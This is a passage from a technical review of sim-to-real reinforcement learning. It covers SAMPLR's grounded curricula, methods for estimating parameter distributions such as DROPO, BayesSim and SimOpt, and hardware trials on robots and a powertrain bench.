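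A robustly Bayes-optimal policy decides well after the histories that rare levels produce, but it can still earn a low return on those levels. This is because V̄ uses the probabilities that follow from the history, not the actual parameters of the level. On a road with 80 percent ice, a Bayes-optimal car enters the first tile fast because it has no evidence of ice yet, and it will probably skid. A car that expected ice would do better on that road, but the fast start is still right under the definition. In the fruit task at q = 0.7, an agent that always eats the banana is robustly Bayes-optimal with ε = 0, yet it earns nothing on apple levels. Its ordinary regret on those levels is 3, compared with 2.31 for the minimax-regret policy.

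### Theorem 1 and levels that the curriculum leaves out

Theorem 1 states that SAMPLR produces a robustly ε-Bayes-optimal policy if two conditions hold. The curriculum must offer the levels on which the policy's regret is highest, and the policy must be within ε of the best for the histories that arise on those levels. Writing π̄∗ for the best grounded policy and D̂ for those histories, the proof is one line:

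Ū_θ(π̄∗) − Ū_θ(π) ≤ Ū_D̂(π̄∗) − Ū_D̂(π) ≤ ε.

The curriculum contains the levels with the largest shortfall, and the shortfall on those levels is at most ε, so it is at most ε on every level θ.

The first inequality holds only if the curriculum maximises the shortfall from the best grounded policy. Maximising ordinary regret, which compares the policy with the best policy for each level, isn't enough. Suppose again that some levels in the fruit task have only a chest worth 2 points, and that the agent always eats the banana and never opens a chest. Its ordinary regret is 3 on apple levels and 2 on chest levels, so the curriculum includes only apple levels. With fictitious transitions, eating the banana is already the right choice there, so the agent's shortfall is zero. On chest levels its shortfall is 2, so the inequality fails. Grounding also gives the agent no incentive to switch fruit,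 so its regret on apple levels stays at 3 and the curriculum keeps selecting them.

This is an example of Beukman and colleagues' objection that a regret-maximising curriculum can break SAMPLR's assumption of shared support (every level possible in reality also occurs in training). Remark 1 still holds, but only for the histories that occur in training, none of which include a room with a chest.

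A curriculum that measured the shortfall from the best grounded policy would avoid the trap, because the shortfall on fruit levels would be zero and the curriculum would favour the chest levels. But calculating the shortfall requires the best grounded policy, which the training is meant to find. SAMPLR instead scores levels by positive value loss, which it computes from the fictitious errors. This score doesn't separate irreducible luck from errors that training could remove, a problem that Korshunova and colleagues warned about for value losses in general. An agent that correctly predicts 3.0 for eating the banana gets 10 in 30 percent of fictitious draws, so its positive errors at that step average 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, however long it trains. A chest that it never opens gives no error. The score therefore favours the fruit levels until the agent happens to open a chest.

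One possible fix is to have a small share of the agent's training come from fresh levels drawn from P̄. Every real level would then have some chance of appearing in training, and the fictitious transitions would keep the decisions unbiased whatever the mix of fresh and replayed levels. The minimax-regret guarantee of Robust Prioritized Level Replay would no longer apply as it stands, because it relies on the agent learning only from replayed levels.

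The proof also has a smaller gap. The definition evaluates each policy on the histories that policy produces, but the middle of the proof evaluates both policies on the histories produced by one of them. The first inequality needs an additional argument to connect the two evaluations.

Both conditions of the theorem also describe the end point of training, and Beukman and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell when training has reached that point.

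### Formula 1 circuits with black ice

The racing experiment tests fictitious transitions, which the fruit experiment couldn't do because SAMPLR is the same as naive grounding there. Each training track was a random closed curve through 12 control points. The car earned 1,000 points in total for visiting all the tiles of a track and lost 0.1 points per time step, so a return of zero means that the points it earned from tiles equaled the points it lost for time.

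The table adds SAMPLR to the three methods compared earlier on the Formula 1 circuits (average returns over ten runs of 5 million training steps, with standard errors):

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Uncorrected curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution, Beta(1, 15) | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
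| 40% of tiles | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

On the true distribution, SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding, so the extra ice in its training hadn't made the car too cautious. At every higher ice rate, it had the best average return. Its lead was largest at 40 percent ice, where its return was about twice that of domain randomization. At 60 percent its return was close to zero, and at 80 percent all four methods did badly.

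SAMPLR's cars encountered more ice per tile during training than the others did, which supports the explanation that practice on ice made the difference.

Jiang and colleagues report that SAMPLR's lead was statistically significant at p < 0.001 for 40 and 60 percent ice and at p < 0.05 for 80 percent. The standard errors in the table suggest weaker evidence. If each training run counts as one observation, the lead over domain randomization has a p-value of about 0.04 at 40 percent ice, 0.02 at 60 percent and 0.14 at 80 percent. Counting each test episode instead would give smaller p-values but ignore the differences between training runs. SAMPLR leads in every row, so a real advantage is likely, though its size is uncertain.

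The gains also come on rare roads. Only about 1 road in 2,100 has 40 percent ice or more, so a gain of 100 points on those roads adds about 0.05 points to the average return, far too little to show up in the first row. Whether the gain is worth having depends on what a failure on ice does to the car, and the reward function doesn't include crashes that injure people.

SAMPLR's training took 42 hours per run, compared with 24 for each of the other methods, because it needed a second simulator. In 42 hours, domain randomization could have trained for almost 9 million steps. But SAMPLR, like naive grounding, made only half as many network updates as domain randomization. For the same number of updates, its advantage was larger.

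Jiang and colleagues tuned the settings on three Formula 1 circuits (Italy, Singapore and Germany) with 20 percent ice. They chose the settings common to all the methods based on domain randomization's performance, which if anything favoured that baseline.

The experiment left out two useful comparisons. None of the four methods used importance weighting, which also lets the curriculum control the ice. The experiment also didn't test fictitious transitions with a fixed distribution that contains extra ice, such as Beta(4, 4). If that combination did as well as SAMPLR, the benefit would come from practice on ice, and the adaptive curriculum would be unnecessary.

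### What the simulator and the belief model must provide

SAMPLR needs a simulator that the algorithm can set to an exact state at every step, while ordinary domain randomization only needs to set the parameters at the start of an episode. Most simulators can save and restore their state. For those that can't, Jiang and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment, which they left to future work.

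The belief model is harder to build for most parameters than it was for ice. An icy tile has no effect until the car reaches it, so the algorithm can redraw the tiles ahead without contradicting what has already happened. A parcel's weight affects the robot's arm as soon as the robot lifts it. If the real parcel weighs 1.1 kilograms, the algorithm can't switch it to 0.5 kilograms in the middle of the lift, because the arm would not have sagged so far under the lighter load. It has to find combinations of weight and arm position that are consistent with the robot's observations. One way is to run many simulators with different parameter values through the same actions and keep those whose observations match. With 20 candidate values for each of three hidden parameters, that takes 8,000 simulators for each history. The belief was also easier to compute in the racing experiment because the Beta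 distribution has a simple update rule and tiles are icy independently of one another.

Jiang and colleagues suggest learning the posterior with a belief model, a network that predicts the hidden parameters from the history. If the model trains on the curriculum's levels, it learns how common each value is under P and reproduces the bias it should remove. If it trains on levels drawn from P̄, it sees few icy histories and will be least accurate in the situations that SAMPLR replays most. Importance weights could correct a model trained on the curriculum's levels, but they would bring back the instability that SAMPLR avoids. Hu and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem. They could choose the policy π₀ that generated their data, so they picked a uniformly random one, partly because it produced varied games for the belief model to learn from.

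The method also requires P̄ for the hidden parameters. In a game of chance, it follows from the rules. For roads or parcels, the engineer needs records, and SAMPLR can use an estimate that improves as samples arrive during training. Jiang and colleagues warn that a biased estimate produces a biased policy, so in a system that serves people, an error in the estimated mix of users could make the policy worse for some groups.

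### SAMPLR since 2022

A brief literature search up to December 2026 found no independent replication of SAMPLR, no direct extension and no use on a physical machine, though a longer search might find some. Obando-Ceron and colleagues examine how the shifts that a curriculum causes affect the stability of training, but not how to correct the policy's decisions. The evidence that fictitious transitions can correct for a biased curriculum therefore comes from one simulated racing task, in which the belief model was exact.

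Jiang and colleagues note that fictitious transitions could in principle work with methods of choosing levels other than Prioritized Level Replay, so an engineer could combine them with a curriculum that widens each parameter's range or with one in which a second network designs the levels. Beukman and colleagues suggest that ReMiDi could use the belief model too.

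## How can the true distribution be estimated from real data?

Records of real roads or parcels rarely list the parameters θ. They contain what a machine did and what happened next, and the engineer has to infer θ from these. Most robotics methods for doing this assume a fixed parameter, such as the mass of one robot, so their estimates narrow to nearly a single value as data accumulates. When friction varies from day to day, these methods produce a training distribution that is much too narrow, because the estimate should converge to the true spread.

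### Four days of friction measurements

Suppose a delivery robot measures the friction of a yard once a day for four days and gets 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each measurement has a random error with a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1).

If the yard's friction never changes, all the differences between measurements are measurement error. The best estimate is the average, 0.6, with a standard error of 0.1/√4 = 0.05. If a simulator drew friction from this estimated distribution, about 95 percent of the values would fall between 0.5 and 0.7, and the policy would get almost no practice at 0.3.

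The variance of the four friction readings is (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09)/3 = 0.067. Measurement error accounts for 0.01 of this. If friction changes from day to day, the remaining 0.057 is real variation, with a standard deviation of about 0.24.

If the friction were constant and the sensor as accurate as the engineer believes, readings this far apart would occur only about once in 6,000 tries. Either the friction varies or the sensor is much less accurate than that. Repeating the measurement within a day would distinguish the two, because a poor sensor would give scattered readings even then.

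If the robot instead takes 100 readings a day and the daily averages stay the same, the engineer who assumes constant friction gets 0.6 ± 0.005. The margin of error is ten times smaller, but the assumption is still wrong. The estimated day-to-day standard deviation barely changes, to 0.26, and is still rough because it is based on only four days. If daily friction follows a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.1 to almost 1, and only more days can narrow it much.

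### One value for all the data, or one for each day

A likelihood is the probability of the recorded data under some assumption about the parameters. Each record here is a transition: the machine was in state s, took action a and reached state s′. A simulator with parameters θ assigns it the probability p(s′ | s, a, θ). If a single θ produced all the data, the likelihood is

L_one(θ) = Π over all transitions of p(s′ | s, a, θ).

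Multiplying this by a prior distribution gives a belief about θ, which narrows as transitions accumulate.

If each day has its own θ, which chance draws from an unknown distribution P, the engineer has to average over the values that each day could have had:

L_day(P) = Π over days of [ Σ_θ P(θ) · Π over that day's transitions of p(s′ | s, a, θ) ].

For a continuous parameter, the sum becomes an integral. The unit can also be an episode, a robot or a parcel, as long as θ stays fixed within it.

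Much of the work on robots uses a third formula, which averages over θ separately for every transition:

L_step(P) = Π over all transitions of [ Σ_θ P(θ) · p(s′ | s, a, θ) ].

This amounts to assuming that friction is redrawn at every step. To compare the three, suppose a yard is either slippery (S) or dry (D), each with probability one half, and a reading always shows which. The robot takes three readings on each of two days.

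| Day 1, day 2 | One value for all data | One value per day | New value per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSS, SSS | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| SSS, DDD | 0 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| SDS, DSD | 0 | 0 | 1/64 |

The per-reading formula gives the same answer in every row because it ignores which day each reading came from. It therefore can't distinguish day-to-day variation from sensor noise unless someone supplies the noise level.

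L_step also counts readings when it should count days. Suppose a quarter of days are slippery and only hard braking reveals the grip of the road. Drivers brake hard 40 times on a dry day but only 10 times on a slippery one, because they notice the ice and drive carefully. In 100 days, the log then contains 3,000 hard stops on dry roads and 250 on slippery ones. Maximising L_step gives an estimate of 7.7 percent slippery days, while maximising L_day gives the correct 25 percent. With the payoffs used earlier (1 point for taking a bend fast on a dry road, −10 on a slippery one), driving fast is worthwhile if the chance of ice is below 9.1 percent. A car that relies on the first estimate therefore drives fast and loses an average of 1.75 points per bend.

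Outside robotics, fitting one value per unit is routine. Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, use drone recordings of motorway traffic to fit a simulator of how drivers follow the car ahead. Its five parameters include the desired speed and the smallest comfortable gap. A pooled model gives every driver the same five values, and an unpooled model fits each driver separately. In between, a hierarchical model gives each driver their own values but draws them all from one population distribution, which it learns at the same time. That distribution includes correlations between parameters, which an engineer would miss by choosing each parameter's range separately. *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling of Noisy Gamma Processes* (2024) sets out the same three options for machines that wear at different rates.

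Zhang and Sun also warn against treating successive measurements as independent. A driver's deviations from the model persist for about five seconds, and ignoring this biases the fit. Similarly, frosty days often follow one another, so 30 consecutive days of road data contain less information about the year than 30 scattered ones.

### Averaging the daily beliefs

Once the engineer has chosen L_day, they can estimate the distribution by using Bayes' rule to turn each day's reading into a probability distribution over that day's true friction, then averaging these daily distributions. Suppose the true day-to-day standard deviation is 0.24 and the robot has measured friction once a day for years. The averaged distribution has a standard deviation of 0.24. A histogram of the raw readings has a standard deviation of 0.26, because it includes the measurement error. Bayes' rule can also correct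 each reading by pulling it towards the average, so that 0.3 becomes about 0.35, but a histogram of these corrected values has a standard deviation of only 0.22, because it leaves out the uncertainty that remains about each day.

Hoang and Koch (2026), in *Source Distribution Estimation by Posterior Averaging*, turn this property into a method that needs only the ability to run the simulator. It starts from a guess at P and repeats two steps:

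1. Simulate data from the current P, and train a network on it to turn an observation into a belief about θ.
2. Apply the network to every real observation, and make the average of the resulting beliefs the new P.

If both steps were exact, no round would move the simulated data further from the real data. Starting from a standard deviation of 1, a hand calculation on the four friction readings gives 0.24 after one round, 0.21 after two and eventually 0.20. The final value is lower than the earlier estimate, also 0.24, because maximum likelihood divides the sum of squares by four instead of three. This difference shrinks with more days of data.

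Hoang and Koch tested the method on three standard problems with 10,000 simulated observations each. They trained a classifier to tell these observations from ones that the fitted distribution produced. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance. On a model of predator and prey populations, earlier methods all scored above 0.96. One version of the new method scored between 0.64 and 0.68 from three of four starting guesses, but 0.98 from the fourth, a range that left out much of the true distribution. The method can't add parameter values that the starting guess rules out, because Bayes' rule keeps a probability of zero at zero. The researchers haven't tested it on real observations or small samples, such as an engineer's 40 days of road data.

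### What SimOpt, BayesSim, DROPO and UncAPS estimate

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018) introduced SimOpt, which adjusts a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters during training. SimOpt trains a policy on the current distribution, then runs the policy a few times on the real robot and in many simulators with different parameters. It then shifts the distribution towards the parameters whose simulated runs look most like the real ones. A cap on each shift keeps the new simulators close to those the policy has trained on.

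SimOpt minimises the average mismatch between simulated and real data, so the distribution it fits represents neither a belief about the parameters nor their real-world spread. An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so with a fixed policy and fixed real data the best distribution puts all its probability on the single best-matching value. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) make this argument in *DROPO* about a related method, DROID, but exempt SimOpt because it retrains the policy between updates. However, SimOpt holds the policy fixed within each update, so the objective still favours a single value.

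*BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) estimates a belief about one fixed θ. The method trains a network on simulated runs with known parameters, and the network then converts a real run into a probability distribution over θ. The researchers used that distribution for domain randomization. When a simulated arm had only one attempt to slide a puck to a target, a policy trained on that distribution did much better than one trained on a uniform range of friction. When the arm could keep correcting its push, the uniform range also worked well.

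In these tests, the "real" data came from ten runs with the same parameters, and the researchers averaged the runs' summary statistics. This procedure would fail if the ten runs were on ten different floors, because the averages might not match any of them. *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (2025), a later paper in this line of research, describes a policy trained this way as a specialist for one specific real environment.

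DROPO fits a spread, using the per-transition formula. It resets the simulator to each recorded state, replays the recorded action with many sampled parameter values, and compares the cloud of simulated next states with the real one. It then adjusts the mean and variance of each parameter to make the real next states as probable as possible. Tiboni and colleagues tested it on a simulated one-legged robot:

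- With fixed masses, DROPO found them almost exactly, and the fitted standard deviations shrank to the lowest value allowed.
- When three of the masses changed every 25 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.25 kilograms, DROPO recovered both the averages and the spread. DROID's estimates collapsed to single values.
- When the simulator's torso was 1 kilogram too light, DROPO gave the other three masses standard deviations of 0.67, 0.21 and 0.83 kilograms, although none of them varied.

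Policies trained on this fictitious spread did almost as well on the correct robot as a policy trained directly on that robot. But the spread came from an inaccurate simulator, and an engineer who took it for P̄ would wrongly expect real robots to vary that way.

DROPO uses a setting, ε, for the variance of the observation noise to separate that noise from variation in the parameters. If ε is too low, DROPO treats noise as parameter variation, and if it is too high, DROPO treats real variation as noise and the estimated distribution collapses to a point. The best results came when ε equalled the true noise variance. Tiboni and colleagues recommend raising ε until the prediction error stops falling noticeably.

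DROPO was also tested on a problem close to that of varying parcels, in which a simulated arm pushed a box whose properties changed after every run, for 50 runs. The true standard deviation of the box's mass was 0.3 kilograms, and DROPO estimated 0.11. For friction, the true value was 0.2 in both directions. DROPO estimated 0.18 in the main direction of pushing but 0.03 sideways, since the box hardly moved sideways. Even so, policies trained on the estimated distribution came close to policies trained on the true one. Policies trained on DROID's single values did noticeably worse, and were also worse than policies trained on uniform ranges with randomly drawn bounds.

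UncAPS, a method by Semage and colleagues, assumes that each parameter has a fixed value plus random noise, and it estimates a probability distribution over the fixed value. It trains one policy that takes the simulator's parameters as an extra input, then runs that policy in the target environment with different values of the input and records the returns. It used 25 trials per task. The engineer must supply the variance of the noise, so UncAPS uses aleatoric uncertainty but doesn't measure it.

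### Why the fit shrinks to a point when the system is fixed

Fickinger and colleagues prove that the collapse DROPO showed on fixed masses is what the per-transition formula should produce. They let P be a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and choose both to maximise L_step. They assume that:

- the transitions are independent and come from one real system with fixed parameters θ∗, which the simulator can reproduce
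- the simulator's transition probabilities are bounded and change continuously with θ
- μ and Σ lie within known limits
- every candidate distribution gives every recorded transition at least some minimum probability
- no normal distribution reproduces the real transitions except the one concentrated entirely on θ∗.

As the number of transitions grows, the fitted μ then converges to θ∗ and the fitted Σ converges to zero. If the log-likelihood also changes smoothly enough with μ and Σ, they converge with probability one.

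The average log-likelihood equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real transition probabilities and those of the mixture, a measure of mismatch that is zero only if the two are identical. If the real system is fixed, a spread of simulators adds scatter that the system doesn't have, so any spread lowers the likelihood.

The fourth assumption is strict enough to rule out ordinary Gaussian noise, but the basic result still holds under a weaker condition on how often very improbable transitions occur. Without the last assumption, the fit converges to the set of distributions that can't be distinguished using the data.

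The theorem doesn't cover a parameter that varies, because no single θ∗ exists. The same reasoning still applies, since the fit moves towards the distribution that best reproduces the recorded transitions. That distribution is P̄ if P̄ is normal, the data can identify it, the log covers many days in their true proportions, and informative transitions are equally common on all of those days. The hard-braking example shows what happens when informative transitions are more common on some days than on others.

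If the log covers only one day, the theorem applies only to that day. A million transitions from that day concentrate the fit on the day's friction with a variance near zero, so the result looks like a precise measurement of the yard's friction. Fickinger and colleagues can replace the independence assumption with a requirement that the recording is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that one long log passes through all conditions in their true proportions. Road data from July alone doesn't meet this requirement. A near-zero variance is therefore evidence that the parameter was constant in the log, and the engineer has to judge separately whether the log is long enough to include the variation.

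### When a measurement is better than a range

Engineers can also make the opposite mistake and spread probability over a parameter they could have measured. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, studied this with two simulated pendulums, one of which represented the real system. Its mass was 2.0 and its length 1.5, and the learner wasn't given either value. An engineer's first guess would have been 1.0 for both.

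One experiment varied the number of measurement runs on the "real" pendulum (0, 5, 10, 25 or 50) and the width of the randomization around the resulting estimate (from zero to 50 percent either way), with ten training runs for each combination. In the measurement runs, random torques swung the pendulum while a noisy sensor recorded its speed. A search then found the mass and length that best predicted the next reading. The return is a sum of penalties, so values closer to zero are better.

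| Measurement runs | Training distribution | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First guess only | −771 |
| 0 | Uniform from 0.3 to 3.0 for both parameters | −749 |
| 10 | Estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | Estimate only | −337 |

Although the uniform range included the true values, it did no better than the wrong guess. Once the researchers had any measurements, adding randomization around the estimate lowered the return, by about 180 points for the widest band with 50 runs. The estimates' average distance from the truth fell only from 1.12 to 0.64, yet the return hardly changed after ten runs, so the policy apparently needed only roughly correct values.

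Rizvi and Tomar point out that they chose favourable conditions. Only two parameters were unknown, and the simulator used the same equations as the "real" pendulum. On a physical machine, much of the error comes from effects the simulator leaves out, such as backlash or delay, which no choice of mass and length can correct. Randomization may help there, as DROPO's fictitious spread did with the wrong torso. Rizvi and Tomar also suspect that the widest bands needed more training. A policy that estimates the physical parameters as it runs might lose less performance when trained on a wide range. On a similar pendulum with varying parameters, a policy using the best estimator of Iannotta and colleagues matched one that received the true values.

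The study concerns one pendulum. If a factory made pendulums of different masses and shipped one policy for all of them, training that policy at a single estimate would repeat the mistake of the engineer who reported 0.6 ± 0.05.

### Different distributions that fit the same data

Pushing a parcel at constant speed takes a force equal to its weight times its friction coefficient. A log of such pushes can be used to estimate only the product, so a heavy, slippery parcel looks the same as a light, rough one. BayesSim found a similar ambiguity when estimating the length and mass of a pole on a cart, where a longer, lighter pole explained the data about as well as a shorter, heavier one. For this reason, the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) calls estimating simulator parameters an ill-posed problem.

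The ambiguity is worse for a distribution than for a single value, because many joint distributions of weight and friction produce the same distribution of pushing forces. *Sourcerer* (2024) chooses the one with the highest entropy among those that reproduce the data. This convention is a reasonable default, but it adds no evidence. The choice does no harm if the robot will only push parcels. If the robot also has to lift them, the frequency of heavy parcels matters, and that can't be estimated from the push log.

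Engineers can distinguish parameters with similar effects by collecting data in which those effects differ. For example, weighing a few parcels would help separate the effect of weight from that of friction. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) warns that errors in several parameters can offset each other and still produce a close match to the recorded motion. Its method designs the robot's movements so that different segments reveal different parameters, and it improved both the estimates and the transfer of policies in simulation. The method estimates one robot's fixed parameters, but an engineer could use such movements on each unit of a fleet.

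### Rare conditions

P̄ is hardest to estimate where mistakes do the most harm. With the payoffs in the icy bend example, the car should slow down if ice occurs on more than 1 day in 11. Thirty dry days in a row are too few to rule that out, because an ice rate as high as 9.5 percent would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time. The engineer needs 32 dry days in a row to rule out rates above the threshold with 95 percent confidence. If a skid loses 1,000 points instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 1 in 1,000, and the engineer needs about 3,000 dry days, which is more than eight years.

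Fitting a smooth curve doesn't solve the problem, because the estimated tail depends on which curve is chosen. For the four friction readings, a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.24 puts 4.6 percent of days below 0.2, while a uniform distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts 1.5 percent there. Four readings are too few to tell which is right. The normal distribution also assigns a small probability to negative friction.

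Other records can help. Weather stations may have decades of data on frost, while the robot has measured friction on only 20 days. The engineer can send the robot out on ten frosty days and ten others, estimate friction separately for each kind, and combine the two estimates in the proportions from the weather records:

P̄(θ) = Σ over weather types w of P(w) · P(θ | w).

Choosing the days this way provides many samples of slippery ground without exaggerating how common it is, but the selection has to depend only on the recorded weather. If the company keeps its robots indoors on the worst frosty days, the log will still understate how slippery frost can be.

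An engineer with enough recorded roads can also train on them directly, as curricula that start from sampled levels do. But this doesn't cover the rare, extreme roads any better. About 1 in 2,100 of the simulated icy roads has at least 40 percent ice, so a sample of 500 roads has a 79 percent chance of containing no road that icy.

### What a wrong estimate costs

The expected return of a policy π is Σ_θ P̄(θ) · J(π, θ). An engineer who is unsure which of several distributions is right can compute the expected return by replacing P̄ with their average, weighted by how probable each one is. A policy that clears its memory after every episode should therefore train on that average. For the friction readings, including uncertainty about the mean raises the standard deviation from 0.24 to 0.27, and uncertainty about the spread makes extreme days even more likely.

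Using the single most probable estimate instead can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that 5 percent of bends are icy and a 30 percent chance that 25 percent are. The most probable rate is below the threshold of 9.1 percent, so a policy trained on it drives fast. But the average rate is 11 percent, at which driving fast loses 0.21 points per bend. Driving slowly when the true rate is below the threshold gives up at most 1 point per bend, while driving fast when it is above the threshold can lose up to 10.

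Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, found a similar asymmetry when choosing how much a learning algorithm should explore after deployment. Too little exploration led to much larger losses than too much. Selecting the algorithm by its average score across many simulators, each fitted to a resampled version of the data, gave lower losses than using one fitted simulator. The spread across these simulators reflects only the limits of the data and vanishes as data accumulates, so it would have to be added to the real variation between days and can't replace it.

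If the plausible distributions lie on both sides of a threshold, an engineer may prefer the distributionally robust objective described earlier, which gives up some average return to protect against the worst of those distributions.

An estimate can have the correct average and still produce a bad policy. If an engineer pools the records of many icy roads and gives every simulated road the average rate of 1 icy tile in 16, the policy gains nothing in training by remembering the tiles it has crossed. The policy then keeps driving fast even after four of ten tiles have been icy, and loses an average of 1.1 points per tile.

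## What has been tested outside simulation?

Jiang and colleagues ran both of their SAMPLR experiments, the fruit task and the icy racing, in simulation, including the racing policies' transfer to Formula 1 circuits after training. They write that the trained policies stay optimal when they move to the real environment. This follows from their proofs if the assumptions hold, but they did not test it on a physical machine, and apparently no one has since.

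Much research on curricula does not go beyond simulation. Gilewicz and colleagues modelled five existing robots but trained and scored every policy in simulation. *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* uses modified versions of two standard simulated tasks, and Wang and colleagues took GACL's target conditions from a level generator. OpenAI, however, trained its cube-solving hand with an adaptive curriculum and ran it on hardware. In ten reported trials, according to *Physical AI*, the hand solved cubes needing 15 face rotations six times and the hardest cubes, which need 26, twice. These counts measure whether the hand could do the task, but not whether the frequency of conditions in its curriculum had distorted its decisions.

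### Trials on physical machines

Hardware trials show that some randomization can be essential. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* reports 79 runs on one trail over four days. In simulation, a policy trained without randomization survived about as often as the other policies, but on the physical bicycle strong vibrations made it fall immediately.

Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, chose how much to randomize before the robot ran the new policy. They trained several critics (networks that predict the policy's future return) so that their predictions would differ on data from outside the training range. Then they recorded ten runs of an older, safe policy on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, and measured how much the critics' predictions differed on those recordings. With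 the simulated body mass varying by 1 kilogram either way, the difference was above the threshold, so they held the policy back. After they widened the range to 3 kilograms and trained a little more, it fell below the threshold. They widened the friction range in the same way. The resulting policy completed every trial, walking for 60 seconds at a time on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo with a 3-kilogram payload.

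In *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, Yu and Liu (2025) let the policy keep training after deployment, so the transfer is not strictly zero-shot. Their robot is a small four-wheeled vehicle with a broken front-left axle. When a detector flags a difference between recent and normal driving, a network estimates the simulator parameters and terrain-map errors that would explain it. The policy then trains for a fifth of a second in simulators drawn from that estimate. On snow, the network estimated a friction of about 0.4 and almost no damping on the front-left wheel, which fits a wheel that spins freely.

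Seven controllers each ran nine times in each of seven places, four in the laboratory and three on snow, mud or wet grass, for 441 runs in all. In the laboratory, every controller always completed the course. Outdoors, the full method succeeded in 70 percent of runs (19 of 27), a version that estimated the physical parameters but not the remaining errors in 52 percent (14 of 27), and a policy trained only on the robot's own driving data in 26 percent. If the full method and the version without error estimates were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in four.

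The third machine is a test bench for car powertrains. The gears between a motor and the wheels have a little play, called backlash, so a sudden change in torque makes them knock and the vehicle shake. In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) compared a conventional controller designed from one nominal model, a policy trained with domain randomization, and a combination in which the policy adds a limited correction to the conventional controller's output. In training, two masses, three damping coefficients and the play varied by up to 50 percent either way. On the bench, they set the play to its nominal 5 millimetres and then to 7.5, the top of the range, and also changed the motion the bench had to follow. They tested five trained policies of each kind without further tuning. The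 table gives the tracking error. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Controller | Simulated, random settings | Simulated, extreme settings | Bench, 5 mm | Bench, 7.5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 3.60 | 0.739 | 1.119 |
| Conventional | 0.65 | 1.67 | 0.263 | 0.369 |
| Randomized policy | 0.95 | 1.48 | 0.400 | 0.546 |
| Combination | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.234 | 0.361 |

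The combination did best on the bench, but at 7.5 millimetres it beat the conventional controller by only 2 percent. The conventional controller has a single result in each bench column, with no measure of variation between runs.

### How often the conditions occur

None of these three studies used data on how often the parameter values occur in practice. In the powertrain study, the better choice of controller depends on those frequencies, because the conventional controller has the lower average error over random settings and the combination has the lower error at the extremes. If a fleet mixes machines at the extreme settings with machines like the random ones, the combination is better when more than about 9 percent of the fleet is at the extremes. The researchers were testing one bench and had no reason to know that share, but a car manufacturer would need it.

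The check that Danesh and colleagues run on the critics tests only whether the training range covers conditions like those in the ten recordings. If nine robots in ten carry nothing and the tenth carries 3 kilograms, a range in which every load is equally common can pass as easily as one with the right proportions. The recordings also reflect only the loads and floors the robot encountered during them. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs representative data and that it randomizes only one parameter at a time.

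The axle was broken in every run Yu and Liu made, so their trials can't show what happens when faults are as rare as in normal use. In simulated tests on rough ground, their detector caught 80 percent of abnormal stretches of driving and raised a false alarm on 7 percent of normal ones. If 1 stretch in 100 is abnormal, only about 1 alarm in 10 is genuine, so false alarms would trigger most of the policy's retraining.

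Yu and Liu's parameter estimate also differs from the correct posterior distribution. They use the network's estimate from the real driving data to choose which parameters to simulate in the next round, then use the updated estimate without correcting for that choice. If both steps use the same driving data, the evidence is counted twice. With a flat prior and normally distributed errors, this makes the estimate's standard deviation about 30 percent too small.

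A second learned component, called a hallucination policy, then pulls the sampled values towards their average. If the average friction is 0.4, it might turn a sample of 0.1 into 0.25. It was added because very slippery or sticky samples produce little reward in a short burst of training. But because it is trained to raise the return, it can learn to leave out difficult conditions, even common ones.

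### Caution under ordinary conditions

Over-caution shows up in ordinary conditions, so a test for it has to include those conditions and a controller that handles them well. The powertrain study comes closest to such a test. In simulation at the nominal settings, the error was 0.59 for the conventional controller, 0.80 for the combination and 0.98 for the randomized policy. On the bench at the nominal 5 millimetres, the randomized policy's error was 52 percent higher than the conventional controller's.

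Yonezawa and colleagues describe the randomized policy's commands as conservative and suspect that the training ranges were too wide. They also suspect friction in the real motor that the simulator left out. They did not test a policy trained on narrower ranges on the bench, which would have helped separate the two causes.

For the four-legged robot, Danesh and colleagues argue that capping the training range at 3 kilograms, instead of the simulator's default of 5, keeps the policy from being too cautious. Their main hardware trials did not include a policy trained on the wider range for comparison. They also chose not to run one policy on the robot, so the trials can't show whether it would have failed.

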